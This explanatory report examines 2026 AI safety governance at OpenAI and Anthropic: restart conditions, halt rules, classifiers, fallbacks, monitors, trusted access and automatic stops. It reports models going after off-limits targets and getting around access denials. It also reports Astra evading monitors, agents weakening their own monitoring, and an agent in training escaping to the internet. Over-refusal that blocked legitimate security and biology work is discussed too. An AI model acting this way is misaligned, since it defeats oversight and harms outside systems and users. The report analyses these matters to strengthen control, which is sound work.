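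Another test, Sandbox Bench, bears directly on whether OpenAI could contain the model. Its 22 challenges are based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses in its internal systems, including programs that control what may leave a network. Astra broke 10 and Sol broke one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these components, because they sit inside further layers of protection, but the result is a good argument against relying on any single layer.

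### Restarting one workload at a time

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, safer way to run code, then reviewed each workload (a training run, test or other computing job) to decide whether it could resume. Some workloads restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

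OpenAI took the same approach to Astra after 7 August, when activities that did not meet the stricter controls had to wait until they did. Under this fail-closed default for decisions, a research job could not run until somebody had established that it met the conditions, whereas normally a job runs unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. Delays in the security work therefore delayed the research, but OpenAI had no temporary permissions to track.

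The main conditions for return were:

- A workload that runs code written by a model needs strong isolation from other systems.
- Breaking one program or service must not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.
- Monitoring must cover all use of Astra with tools, with alerts that staff have to resolve within a set time.
- Astra's saved versions need encryption and tighter access controls.
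- A new Astra model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and then goes through a period of restricted use before it becomes widely available inside the company.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This is a good order, because researchers need access to a dangerous model to learn how to control it.

OpenAI acknowledged that meeting the conditions caused long delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The pause was probably more than symbolic, since a significant number of workloads were still waiting on 18 August and the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

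But the arrangement was fail-closed only for individual workloads. Any job that met the conditions could continue, including further training of Astra, so OpenAI never stopped the model's development as a whole. It also wrote the conditions while the work was under way and did not publish a test that a workload had to pass. Outsiders can see what kinds of control the company wanted but not how strong each had to be.

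OpenAI has since added a technical default for training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's account of 18 November, describes how training stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

### Who approved the restarts

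OpenAI has published more about how it approved the launch than about how it approved the restarts. Before the release, staff compiled an internal report on the safeguards. According to the system card, this report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The company published a summary of the report but not the recommendation.

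OpenAI writes only that "we" examined the workloads and "we" resumed the large run. Its August and September posts do not identify who approved the restarts or mention a recommendation from the advisory group. OpenAI may well have consulted the group, and the framework requires it to keep internal records of the group's decisions. Employees can ask for a summary, but the public cannot. The public therefore does not know whether the person who approved a restart was also responsible for getting the research finished.

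The framework is part of the problem because it describes the approval process mainly in terms of deployments. The advisory group reviews each deployment and recommends whether to proceed. The framework also requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, but it has no equivalent step-by-step procedure for letting a training run resume. Its general rule is that leadership makes all final decisions and accepts the residual risk, so the chief executive or a delegate was presumably the risk owner for the 28 August run, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

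### The evidence for release

OpenAI had to show that Astra was safe enough both when a customer wants to misuse it and when the model itself does something nobody authorised.

The main published figure on misuse is the rate at which the model resists jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests target the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in normal use. Automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, so a poor score for Sol was to be expected. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training Astra, to check that the model had not simply learned to recognise one style of attack.

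By this measure, Astra complied 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but it would not be enough on its own to stop a patient attacker. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker may also trigger a classifier or lose the account. The calculation still shows why OpenAI needed further safeguards, such as classifiers and monitoring in production, and why it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

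To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI built an evaluation modelled on the Hugging Face incident. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second target in the surrounding test system, which was off limits to the model. Stealing this target took real effort but was easier than solving the assigned problem. OpenAI instructed the model to develop attacks and prevented the cybersecurity safeguards from intervening. Sol went after the off-limits targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3 percent of the time, so it had many opportunities to cheat.

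This is encouraging evidence about the behaviour that caused the incident. OpenAI did not train Astra on copies of this test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. But the test involved only two planted services and one kind of exercise, and OpenAI cautions that a result of zero does not prove that the model would respect every boundary. A related test showed that Astra had not learned to accept every refusal. When it met everyday obstacles at work, such as a message denying it access, it looked for a way around them in 19 percent of tests, compared with 64 percent for Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and other safeguards might have stopped the model.

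In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, the company also disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's.

OpenAI decided that its safeguards together reduced the risk of severe harm sufficiently. The published results show that Astra behaved better than Sol, but not that the remaining risk was low enough. Sol was a High model, and a more capable model has to behave better than its predecessor just to keep the risk constant. OpenAI had not announced a pass mark for either figure beforehand, so readers cannot tell whether 85 percent would also have been enough.

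### Whether OpenAI followed the halt rule

On a strict reading, OpenAI did not follow its framework, which requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests in August, restarted its largest run on 28 August, and released the model on 3 September, without first publishing a Critical standard in the framework.

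OpenAI could offer three defences, although it has not set them out in this form. The first is that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. It did not confirm that level until 1 September, by which time the new controls were in place. The halt rule does not clearly cover a model that may be Critical, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy did. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for a model that the company expects to reach Critical, but does not explicitly require a halt. But if only a formal finding triggers the halt, a company can keep training until it finishes its evaluation.

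The second defence is that the rule uses the word "specified", not "published". OpenAI described stronger requirements for isolation, network access and monitoring on 18 August, ten days before the large run resumed, and it may have had a more detailed standard internally. This defence is fair for security during training but weaker for protections against misuse. On 1 September the company stated that its safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra's most dangerous abilities and rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. These are goals, and OpenAI did not say how a tester would determine whether a safeguard had met them.

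The third defence is that a complete halt might have delayed the work needed to end it. OpenAI could not have tested its new safeguards on Astra without running the model, and it used some of the smaller training runs to check the model's behaviour before a larger one. Nuclear regulators recognise a similar problem when stopping a reactor carries its own risk. But the halt rule has no exception for safety work, and OpenAI did not limit the continuing work to safety research.

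OpenAI therefore judged case by case whether its controls were sufficient, first for each workload and then for the launch. It departed from the rule by reading it narrowly. It could instead have written an exception of a page or two, naming the training that would continue, the controls used in place of the missing standard, the person who accepted the risk, and the date by which the standard had to be ready. Outsiders could then have checked OpenAI's decisions, even if those decisions had been the same.

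### Reactions and the promised new framework

Chief executive Sam Altman presented the slowdown as OpenAI keeping its word. Axios quotes him as saying the company had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause and argued that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that is. Andrew Freedman, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also considered the effort legitimate and expected its duration to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping.

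The most relevant criticism predates Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, objected that OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond to Critical capabilities. It also argued that a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk means very little, because that would be the right requirement at any level of danger. OpenAI used the same wording when it approved its first Critical model. The commentary also predicted that leadership would do as it wished even if the advisory group objected. The Astra case does not settle this, because there is no public sign that the two disagreed.

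OpenAI has acknowledged that its Preparedness Framework needs to change. It announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 10 November, the latest entries on its *Safety* news page included a new tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads and a specialised cybersecurity model, but no new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes the company's controls from training to deployment and is not a new version of the framework. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May explains how the company complies with laws in California and Europe, and leaves the Preparedness Framework as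 the foundation.

The delay matters for Astra's successors, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Critical is the highest level in the 2025 framework, so a model that is even better at hacking does not cross another threshold. OpenAI has to assess a new model if the model could pose risks that an existing safeguards report does not address, but OpenAI decides whether the old report still applies. It can also reuse safeguards from earlier launches. Once OpenAI has accepted one set of safeguards as sufficient for a Critical model, the halt rule gives it little reason to stop again for a more capable one.

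## Blocking, pausing and falling back in Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

When Anthropic or OpenAI approves a launch, it assumes that certain safeguards will be running when customers use the model. These safeguards act on each request, usually within seconds and with no staff watching. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, passes some flagged requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's monitoring can pause or stop GPT-6 Astra during a task. Both companies also loosen some safeguards for customers they have vetted.

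### The path of a request

A request to a guarded model goes through several checks before the user gets an answer. Their order varies, and some run at the same time.

| Point on the path | If the safeguard objects | If the safeguard is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | The user gets standard or stricter safeguards, or no access | Not disclosed for an outage; on newer OpenAI models, a missing setting means standard safeguards |
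| Model refusal | The model declines to help | No separate outage is possible, because the model itself does the refusing |
| Classifier | Fable 5 refuses or a weaker model answers; OpenAI may block, slow or reroute the request | Not disclosed by either company |
| Monitor | Astra's task pauses or stops | Not disclosed |
| Answer from a fallback model | The weaker model may refuse too | The original refusal stands |

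The account check determines which rules apply to the rest of the path. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and it relaxes some refusals for vetted security professionals. With earlier models, if a vetted customer's software sent a request through the API without specifying the access setting, OpenAI applied the loosest level the customer was approved for. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it applies standard refusals instead. A programmer who forgets the setting can no longer loosen a safeguard by accident, although the vetted customer gets fewer answers.

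A model's own refusals cannot go offline while the model is running, but a jailbreak can defeat them without raising an alarm, which is one reason to add a classifier. Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

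Fable's classifiers can also interrupt an answer partway through. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains to Anthropic's customers that the user keeps the text that has already arrived, and the weaker model can continue from there. Any dangerous text sent before the classifier reacts has therefore already reached the user.

Monitors cover a longer stretch of activity, which matters because attackers can get past some classifiers by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking steps or spreading it across several accounts, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. Astra's misalignment monitor is itself a set of classifiers, which check the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is doing something nobody authorised. OpenAI runs it whenever Astra uses tools for an outside customer, which takes significant computing power.

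Anthropic has documented that a flagged request stays refused if the weaker model is overloaded or the customer has used up its allowance. The same happens if a customer's programmers forget to set up a fallback. Bricken and colleagues warn that this is easy to forget in features, such as retry buttons, that build their own requests. Both cases are fail-closed, but they concern the weaker model. Neither company has disclosed what happens if a classifier crashes or takes too long to reply.

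Companies have some reason for secrecy, since an attacker who knew that a classifier failed open could try to overload it. But a company whose system fails closed could say so at little risk, because an attacker would gain only a way to disrupt the service.

### Illustration: a classifier that is down for 43 minutes

Suppose a classifier is available 99.9 percent of the time. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the classifier is down for about 43 minutes a month. If a service receives 10 million requests spread evenly over the month, about 10,000 would arrive during that downtime. Those requests would reach the model unscreened if the classifier fails open, or go unanswered if it fails closed.

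Most of those 10,000 requests would be harmless, and an attacker would not normally know when the gap was coming. However, they could use software to resend a forbidden request until it got through. The damage depends on the attack. If making a weapon takes long and repeated help, as Anthropic argues, 43 minutes is not much time, but a single working exploit for a common program could be useful immediately.

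A second classifier would help a great deal if the two failed independently. If each had 99.9 percent uptime, both would be down at once for 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or about 2.6 seconds a month. The eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms shows that a company should not count on independent failures. A single classifier with 99.9 percent uptime would take more than 900 years to accumulate eleven months of downtime, so short crashes are probably a smaller danger than a route on which nobody has switched the classifier on.

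Anthropic could reduce the disruption from an outage by sending every request to Fable's fallback model, but only if that model's safeguards did not depend on the failed component.

### A weaker model, a pause or a stop

At launch, Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests on these subjects, and users received a notice. Fable 5.2, the current version, works similarly, but Opus 5 now answers flagged requests on biology, chemistry and some work on developing AI models, while Opus 4.8 still answers those on offensive cybersecurity. No other model answers when a user tries to extract Fable's hidden reasoning.

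Users of Anthropic's apps can turn off the switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

Falling back to Opus is a good compromise where the danger comes from Fable's extra ability. A student with a harmless question about viruses still gets a decent answer, and an attacker gets only what they could have got from Opus anyway. The safety of this approach therefore depends on Opus, which has its own classifiers. It also depends on screening each request, because when several AI agents share a task, the agent that triggered the block moves to Opus while the others stay on Fable.

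A visible fallback lets an attacker learn which wording triggered the classifier. Partly for this reason, Anthropic now charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, so that large-scale probing costs money. It did not charge for these in June. The charges apply to biology, distillation and AI development, where the company says false alarms are least common. Cybersecurity is not on that list, which suggests that its classifier raises more false alarms.

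In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra's misalignment monitor may pause the task and ask the user to review the action. In the API, it stops the task, as OpenAI explained before the launch. Stopping makes sense there because the customer is often a program with nobody watching. It is the most clearly fail-closed of the three responses, although it can leave work half done.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ less than this comparison suggests. OpenAI handles suspected customer misuse separately from misalignment, and it tells its security customers that it may send a risky request to a fallback model, as Anthropic does.

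Codex has another check, called auto-review, in which a second model can block a command and give a reason, and the working model must accept the refusal. In a test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal 5 percent of the time, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. OpenAI wrote the test after training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on it.

### When the user reviews the flag

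User review is fail-closed only if the user wants to prevent the harm. Suppose someone asks Astra to tidy a folder and it is about to delete the company's backups. The user knows what they meant and stands to lose the files, so asking them is a sound safeguard as long as the task waits for an answer. It is probably better than asking a reviewer at OpenAI who doesn't know the user.

Suppose the user wants data from another company's server, and Astra has found a way around the login. The user benefits if the task continues, and nobody asks the company that owns the server. An attacker who has stolen an account would approve the action too. In such cases the pause does little more than delay the action, so the safeguard effectively fails open. The harm in the Hugging Face incident also fell on an outside company.

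OpenAI can fairly reply that the monitor is meant to catch a misbehaving model, and that other safeguards, which can block a request without asking the user, deal with malicious users. But a malicious user could exploit an action in which the model oversteps, and OpenAI has not published which flags a user may clear or whether it checks people who approve many of them. It has a stricter rule for its own research, where it expects staff to pause an activity after a highest-priority alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

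A similar division would work for customers. Users could clear flags on actions that affect only their own files and accounts, while flagged actions against anyone else's systems would stop until OpenAI had reviewed them. This would use OpenAI staff time and delay some legitimate security tests, but it would take the decision away from the person with the most to gain.

OpenAI expects the monitor to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Users doing such work get tired of warnings, and someone who has approved 20 harmless actions is likely to review the next one less carefully.

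OpenAI also instructs Astra to ask for approval itself, for example before it makes a purchase. In tests with deliberately confusing workplace tasks, these instructions reduced Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8 to 4.3 percent, but its rate of data leaks was about the same (4.3 percent without them and 4.5 percent with them). This kind of approval step works only when the model recognises that it should ask.

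A pause also protects only against actions that the monitor detects. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. The Stack quotes Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, on tests by the country's AI Security Institute, which found that Astra can solve much harder problems without showing its reasoning and has more control over what appears in that reasoning. These findings are about what Astra can do, and other tests suggest that it is less inclined than Sol to break rules.

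### Trusted access as a standing exception

Trusted access, the exemption for vetted users, is a standing exception because it continues until somebody ends it. Its compensating controls are vetting, account security and monitoring.

Anthropic used an extreme version for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release, so it restricted access instead, giving the model only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. In June the company released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 had the full safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

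This approach works only if outsiders cannot gain access. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview in the spring had not been vetted for it.

Both companies now run larger programmes that require an application. OpenAI's Daybreak has a Blue level, which reduces refusals for verified defensive work, and a Red level for tasks such as penetration testing, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) links to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

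| Programme | Vetting | Controls that remain | What can end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Proof of identity and age, a paid plan, and a physical security key | Usage policies and most existing safeguards | Weaker account security, loss of an eligible plan, or a decision by OpenAI |
| Cyber Verification Program | Identity or business checks, with evidence of security work at the higher levels | Monitoring with stored data, limits on users, and blocks on prohibited uses | Breaking the rules, or failing the security requirements |
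| Mythos Preview | Selection by Anthropic | Restriction to chosen partners | Withdrawal by Anthropic |

Vetting is stricter when the permitted work is more dangerous. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs a credential such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has a recent client reference or similar evidence. Anthropic reviews applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations may have to pass an outside company's business check before OpenAI assesses whether they are suitable.

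Neither company's guidance on applying for and keeping access sets a date when an approval expires and the customer must be vetted again. Some of the conditions partly make up for this. API keys under Defense Access expire within seven days, so a key kept by a former employee soon stops working. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 approved users for Red Team Access or 25 for Specialized Access, all its workspaces in Anthropic's developer console lose access until it is back within the limit. These rules are fail-closed, but they cover the security of the customer's account, so an organisation could meet all of them even after changing owners or starting to work for a hostile government.

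Both companies have given existing users a deadline to meet tighter security requirements. Individual Daybreak users needed a physical security key by 1 October 2026. Defense Access customers have until 15 December to stop using API keys and adopt sign-in methods that resist phishing. Each deadline gives existing users an exception to the new requirement with a fixed end date.

OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts and invited their holders to reapply. Defenders who had done nothing wrong lost access, and OpenAI apologised. But the evidence behind the approvals was no longer reliable, so leaving access in place during a recheck would have been fail-open.

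Anthropic has been less strict with existing members. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* states that Glasswing partners will move to Specialized Access without a new approval for current models. These partners, the earliest members, can therefore keep the loosest safeguards.

Anthropic requires customers in the programme to let it keep their data so that it can detect misuse, but it makes a further exception for organisations already exempt from this requirement for Fable or Mythos. It plans to let eligible organisations store the data on systems they control. Until then, Anthropic applies looser classifiers to the exempt customers and keeps fewer records on them, which makes a stolen account harder to investigate.

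On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US government export control directive. The suspension cut off vetted partners using Mythos 5 as well as the public using Fable 5. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5.

### Illustration: 10,000 legitimate requests blocked

A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent wrongly blocks one legitimate request in a thousand. If customers send 10 million legitimate requests, it blocks 10,000 of them. Suppose attackers also send 1,000 harmful requests and the classifier blocks 99 percent of them, or 990. Only about one in eleven blocked requests would then be harmful, even though the classifier is very accurate by ordinary standards.

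A developer can catch more attacks by blocking more borderline requests. Suppose a broader setting catches 999 of the 1,000 harmful requests but raises the false-positive rate to 1 percent. It stops nine more attacks and blocks 90,000 more legitimate requests, or 10,000 for each extra attack stopped. That could be worth it if one successful attack might lead to a biological weapon, but clearly not if the attacks are routine spam. A fallback makes false positives less harmful, because most of those 90,000 requests would get a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

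False alarms disrupt long tasks most. If an agent sends 500 requests during a job and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent. In practice, the alarms would probably cluster in certain subjects, so most jobs would run without interruption and a few would be nearly impossible to finish.

Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions at launch. This figure is not directly comparable to the false-positive rate in the illustration, because it includes correct blocks and one session may contain many requests. Anthropic has not published the share of legitimate requests that Fable's classifiers block, and OpenAI has not published the equivalent share for Astra, so outsiders cannot calculate how much either system hinders legitimate users.

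### Complaints and recalibration

Security professionals met this problem before Fable. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a practitioner who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to help analyse a worm that searched for Claude Code's own files. The practitioner asked in detail how the worm found and sent out login tokens, which is useful to a defender but could also help someone copy the worm. Claude Code refused and referred the practitioner to the verification programme.

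Anthropic deliberately blocks more than it considers dangerous. Its explanation of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers divides requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk uses that could help either attackers or defenders, and benign uses. Anthropic blocks prohibited and high-risk requests, and because of a "safety margin" it also blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones. It lists reverse-engineering malware as benign, but advises people whose malware analysis is blocked to apply for verified access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which may be too slow for a defender responding to an attack in progress.

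Fable 5's launch brought more complaints, including some about a hidden restriction on AI research. Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic admitted it had set the safeguards too strictly and promised to show users when this restriction applied. Hiding a restriction gives attackers less information about how to get around it, but honest users cannot tell when it is causing their poor results, so they cannot report mistakes.

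Blocking and falling back also interfere with outside testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or sent them to Opus. Some evaluators also held back their private test questions because Anthropic would store them for 30 days. This storage helps Anthropic find new attacks, but it weakened outside testing.

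Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost everything in biology blocked. It explained in August that refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly reach Fable, but those about virology, toxicology and drug design still go to Opus.

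The broad block was a reasonable temporary measure. Anthropic first blocked too much, which was the safer error, and corrected it within two months while a less capable model remained available. If it had started with a narrow classifier and widened it after finding misuse, it could not have taken back the answers already given. The weakness was that Anthropic set no date for reviewing the block, so biologists had to rely on the company to keep working on the problem.

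The balance is less clear in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and blocking a defender may leave a flaw unfixed. Fable's classifiers seem to offer real protection. An outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledges that its limits will also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses.

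Later models still restrict legitimate users. Anthropic tells Fable 5.2 users to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity and does not recommend the model for professional biology. GPT-6.2 Astra, like the first Astra, has standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue, so OpenAI does not relax refusals on its strongest general model even for individual defenders who have passed every check. Blue users can get relaxed refusals by switching to the weaker GPT-6 Sol.

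Only Daybreak Red reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals cannot apply for it. OpenAI says some individuals may have it "as an exception", but does not state the criteria, who approves the exception or when it ends.

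## Safety cases, vetoes and automatic pauses in OpenAI's training guidelines

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, which takes place before a model reaches customers. The company wants a written safety argument before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model starts or continues. The guidelines also set out who may block a run and when it should stop automatically.

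Eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines, an agent in training reached the public internet, and the company took two and a half hours to stop it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, so it published the guidelines during the pause.

### What OpenAI wants in writing before a run

OpenAI wrote that the documentation for a training run would ideally amount to a safety case, but called this an "aspirational north star". It expects that making safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. The Chinese journalist 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to keep revising them over the following weeks. The guidelines are therefore closer to a description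 of good practice than to a binding policy.

The documentation should cover three layers of protection. The first is alignment training, which aims to avoid teaching the model bad habits. People and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would let a model earn a high score without doing the work. They also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, since this would make good test results less convincing.

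The next layer is containment. OpenAI wants several barriers around both the model's sandbox and the research systems underneath it, and wants testers to keep attacking them. It also wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. The last layer is monitoring, which should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds, though a monitor tuned this way will usually raise more false alarms.

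How much each layer contributes depends on the stage. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring there. Containment protects much less once staff use a model for ordinary work, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The claim that the model cannot reach the internet, for example, may support a training run but is false at this later stage. The same argument therefore cannot justify both stages, and OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves from one to the next.

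### Dissent, vetoes and accountability

Once the team has written its argument, another person looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to reply. The wording leaves open whether the dissenter comes from another team or the same one. It should be someone from outside. A colleague working on the training run knows where the problems are likely to be, but may have helped to create them and probably wants the run to finish. An outsider is freer to object, provided that OpenAI gives them full access and enough time to understand the work.

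The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

An individual veto catches more mistakes than a majority vote but also causes more needless delay. Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 50 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw. The chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, while the chance that a majority does is 50 percent. If each reviewer also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound run, a veto blocks about 27 percent of sound runs and a majority vote blocks about 3 percent. For a run that could cause severe harm, the extra delay is probably worth it. The real benefit is smaller than in this example because the reviewers all work for the same company and read the same document. If the document leaves out a problem, they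 may all miss it.

A veto also differs from a required signature when a reviewer is ill or has not finished reading. The run waits if it needs three signatures (fail-closed) but can go ahead if it only needs the absence of a veto (fail-open). A company could describe either rule as giving each reviewer a veto.

It is also unclear how the veto fits with the Preparedness Framework, which has not yet been replaced and lets the chief executive or a delegate make the final decision. If that rule takes precedence, the veto works only as long as the chief executive respects it.

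The senior leaders in charge of a run answer directly for its safety argument and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts safety in their performance reviews. This gives the run a risk owner. OpenAI did not publicly name one when it restarted Astra's training in August. Counting safety in reviews could backfire, since a leader whose review suffers after an incident has a reason to play the incident down. Two measures reduce this danger. Internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, may see the safety argument, and auditors get enough access to check it. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can also propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement.

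The guidelines also say that OpenAI should have a plan ready in case someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a run's safety argument, such as a new security flaw. The plan should immediately pause every affected run, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. This is a good rule because several runs may share the same infrastructure, so one flaw may undermine all their safety arguments at once. However, someone still has to recognize that the discovery matters and start the plan.

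### Which stops are automatic

OpenAI has published several rules for stopping research since August, and they start from different events.

The August rule gives staff 30 minutes to clear a highest-priority alert. If they can't, OpenAI wrote, they are "expected to pause the activity". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the run stops in this case, which makes the rule sound more automatic than it was. The burden of proof is fail-closed because doubt is a reason to stop, but the pause depends on people who may be tired, busy or reluctant to interrupt an expensive run.

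The September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. The pause does not cover cases where someone acknowledges the alert but then takes hours to decide what to do.

In November OpenAI described the tool that carries out a stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents it as a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output, including training, tests and data processing. Control Room works by withdrawing permission, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains:

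1. A monitor examines what the model is doing and, depending on the risk, alerts staff or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

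The process takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores the result of an earlier permission check, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted in 1975. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. The check takes place where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, frontier research models produce no output until it is working again. This is the clearest technical fail-closed rule OpenAI has published. It also causes relatively little disruption, because an outage delays research but does not cut off any customers. 凤凰网 notes that OpenAI was still extending the system to its other research, and that services for customers have separate arrangements for taking a model offline.

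| Event | What should happen | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| A senior reviewer vetoes a run | The run does not start or continue | No, a person decides |
| New facts undermine the safety argument | OpenAI pauses every affected run | No, someone has to recognise the problem |
| Staff cannot clear a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes (August rule) | Staff pause the activity | No |
| Nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time | The run pauses | Yes |
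| A monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet | The job stops, and security staff receive an alert | Yes |
| Control Room receives an order to stop a job | Output ends within 35 seconds | Yes, but a person may have to give the order |
| Control Room fails | All output from frontier research models stops | Yes |

A failed monitor is a harder problem because Control Room acts when it receives an order. If the monitor fails and sends none, the job may keep running unless another check detects the failure. ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring of them. A safer design would require the monitor to send a regular signal that it is working, and would withdraw the job's permission if the signal stopped.

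### The training run of 20 September

The incident that preceded the guidelines shows how long it can take to stop a training run. An agent working on a task that involved searching found a gap in the sandbox's network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

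The agent therefore had access for about 12 + 150 = 162 minutes. Different stop rules, had they worked, would have produced very different results:

| Rule | Approximate time with access |
|---|---|
| What happened | 162 minutes |
| Pause if nobody acknowledges the alert | 162 minutes, because somebody did |
| Pause 30 minutes after the alert unless staff clear it | 42 minutes |
| Automatic stop at the alert, taking up to 35 seconds | Less than 13 minutes |

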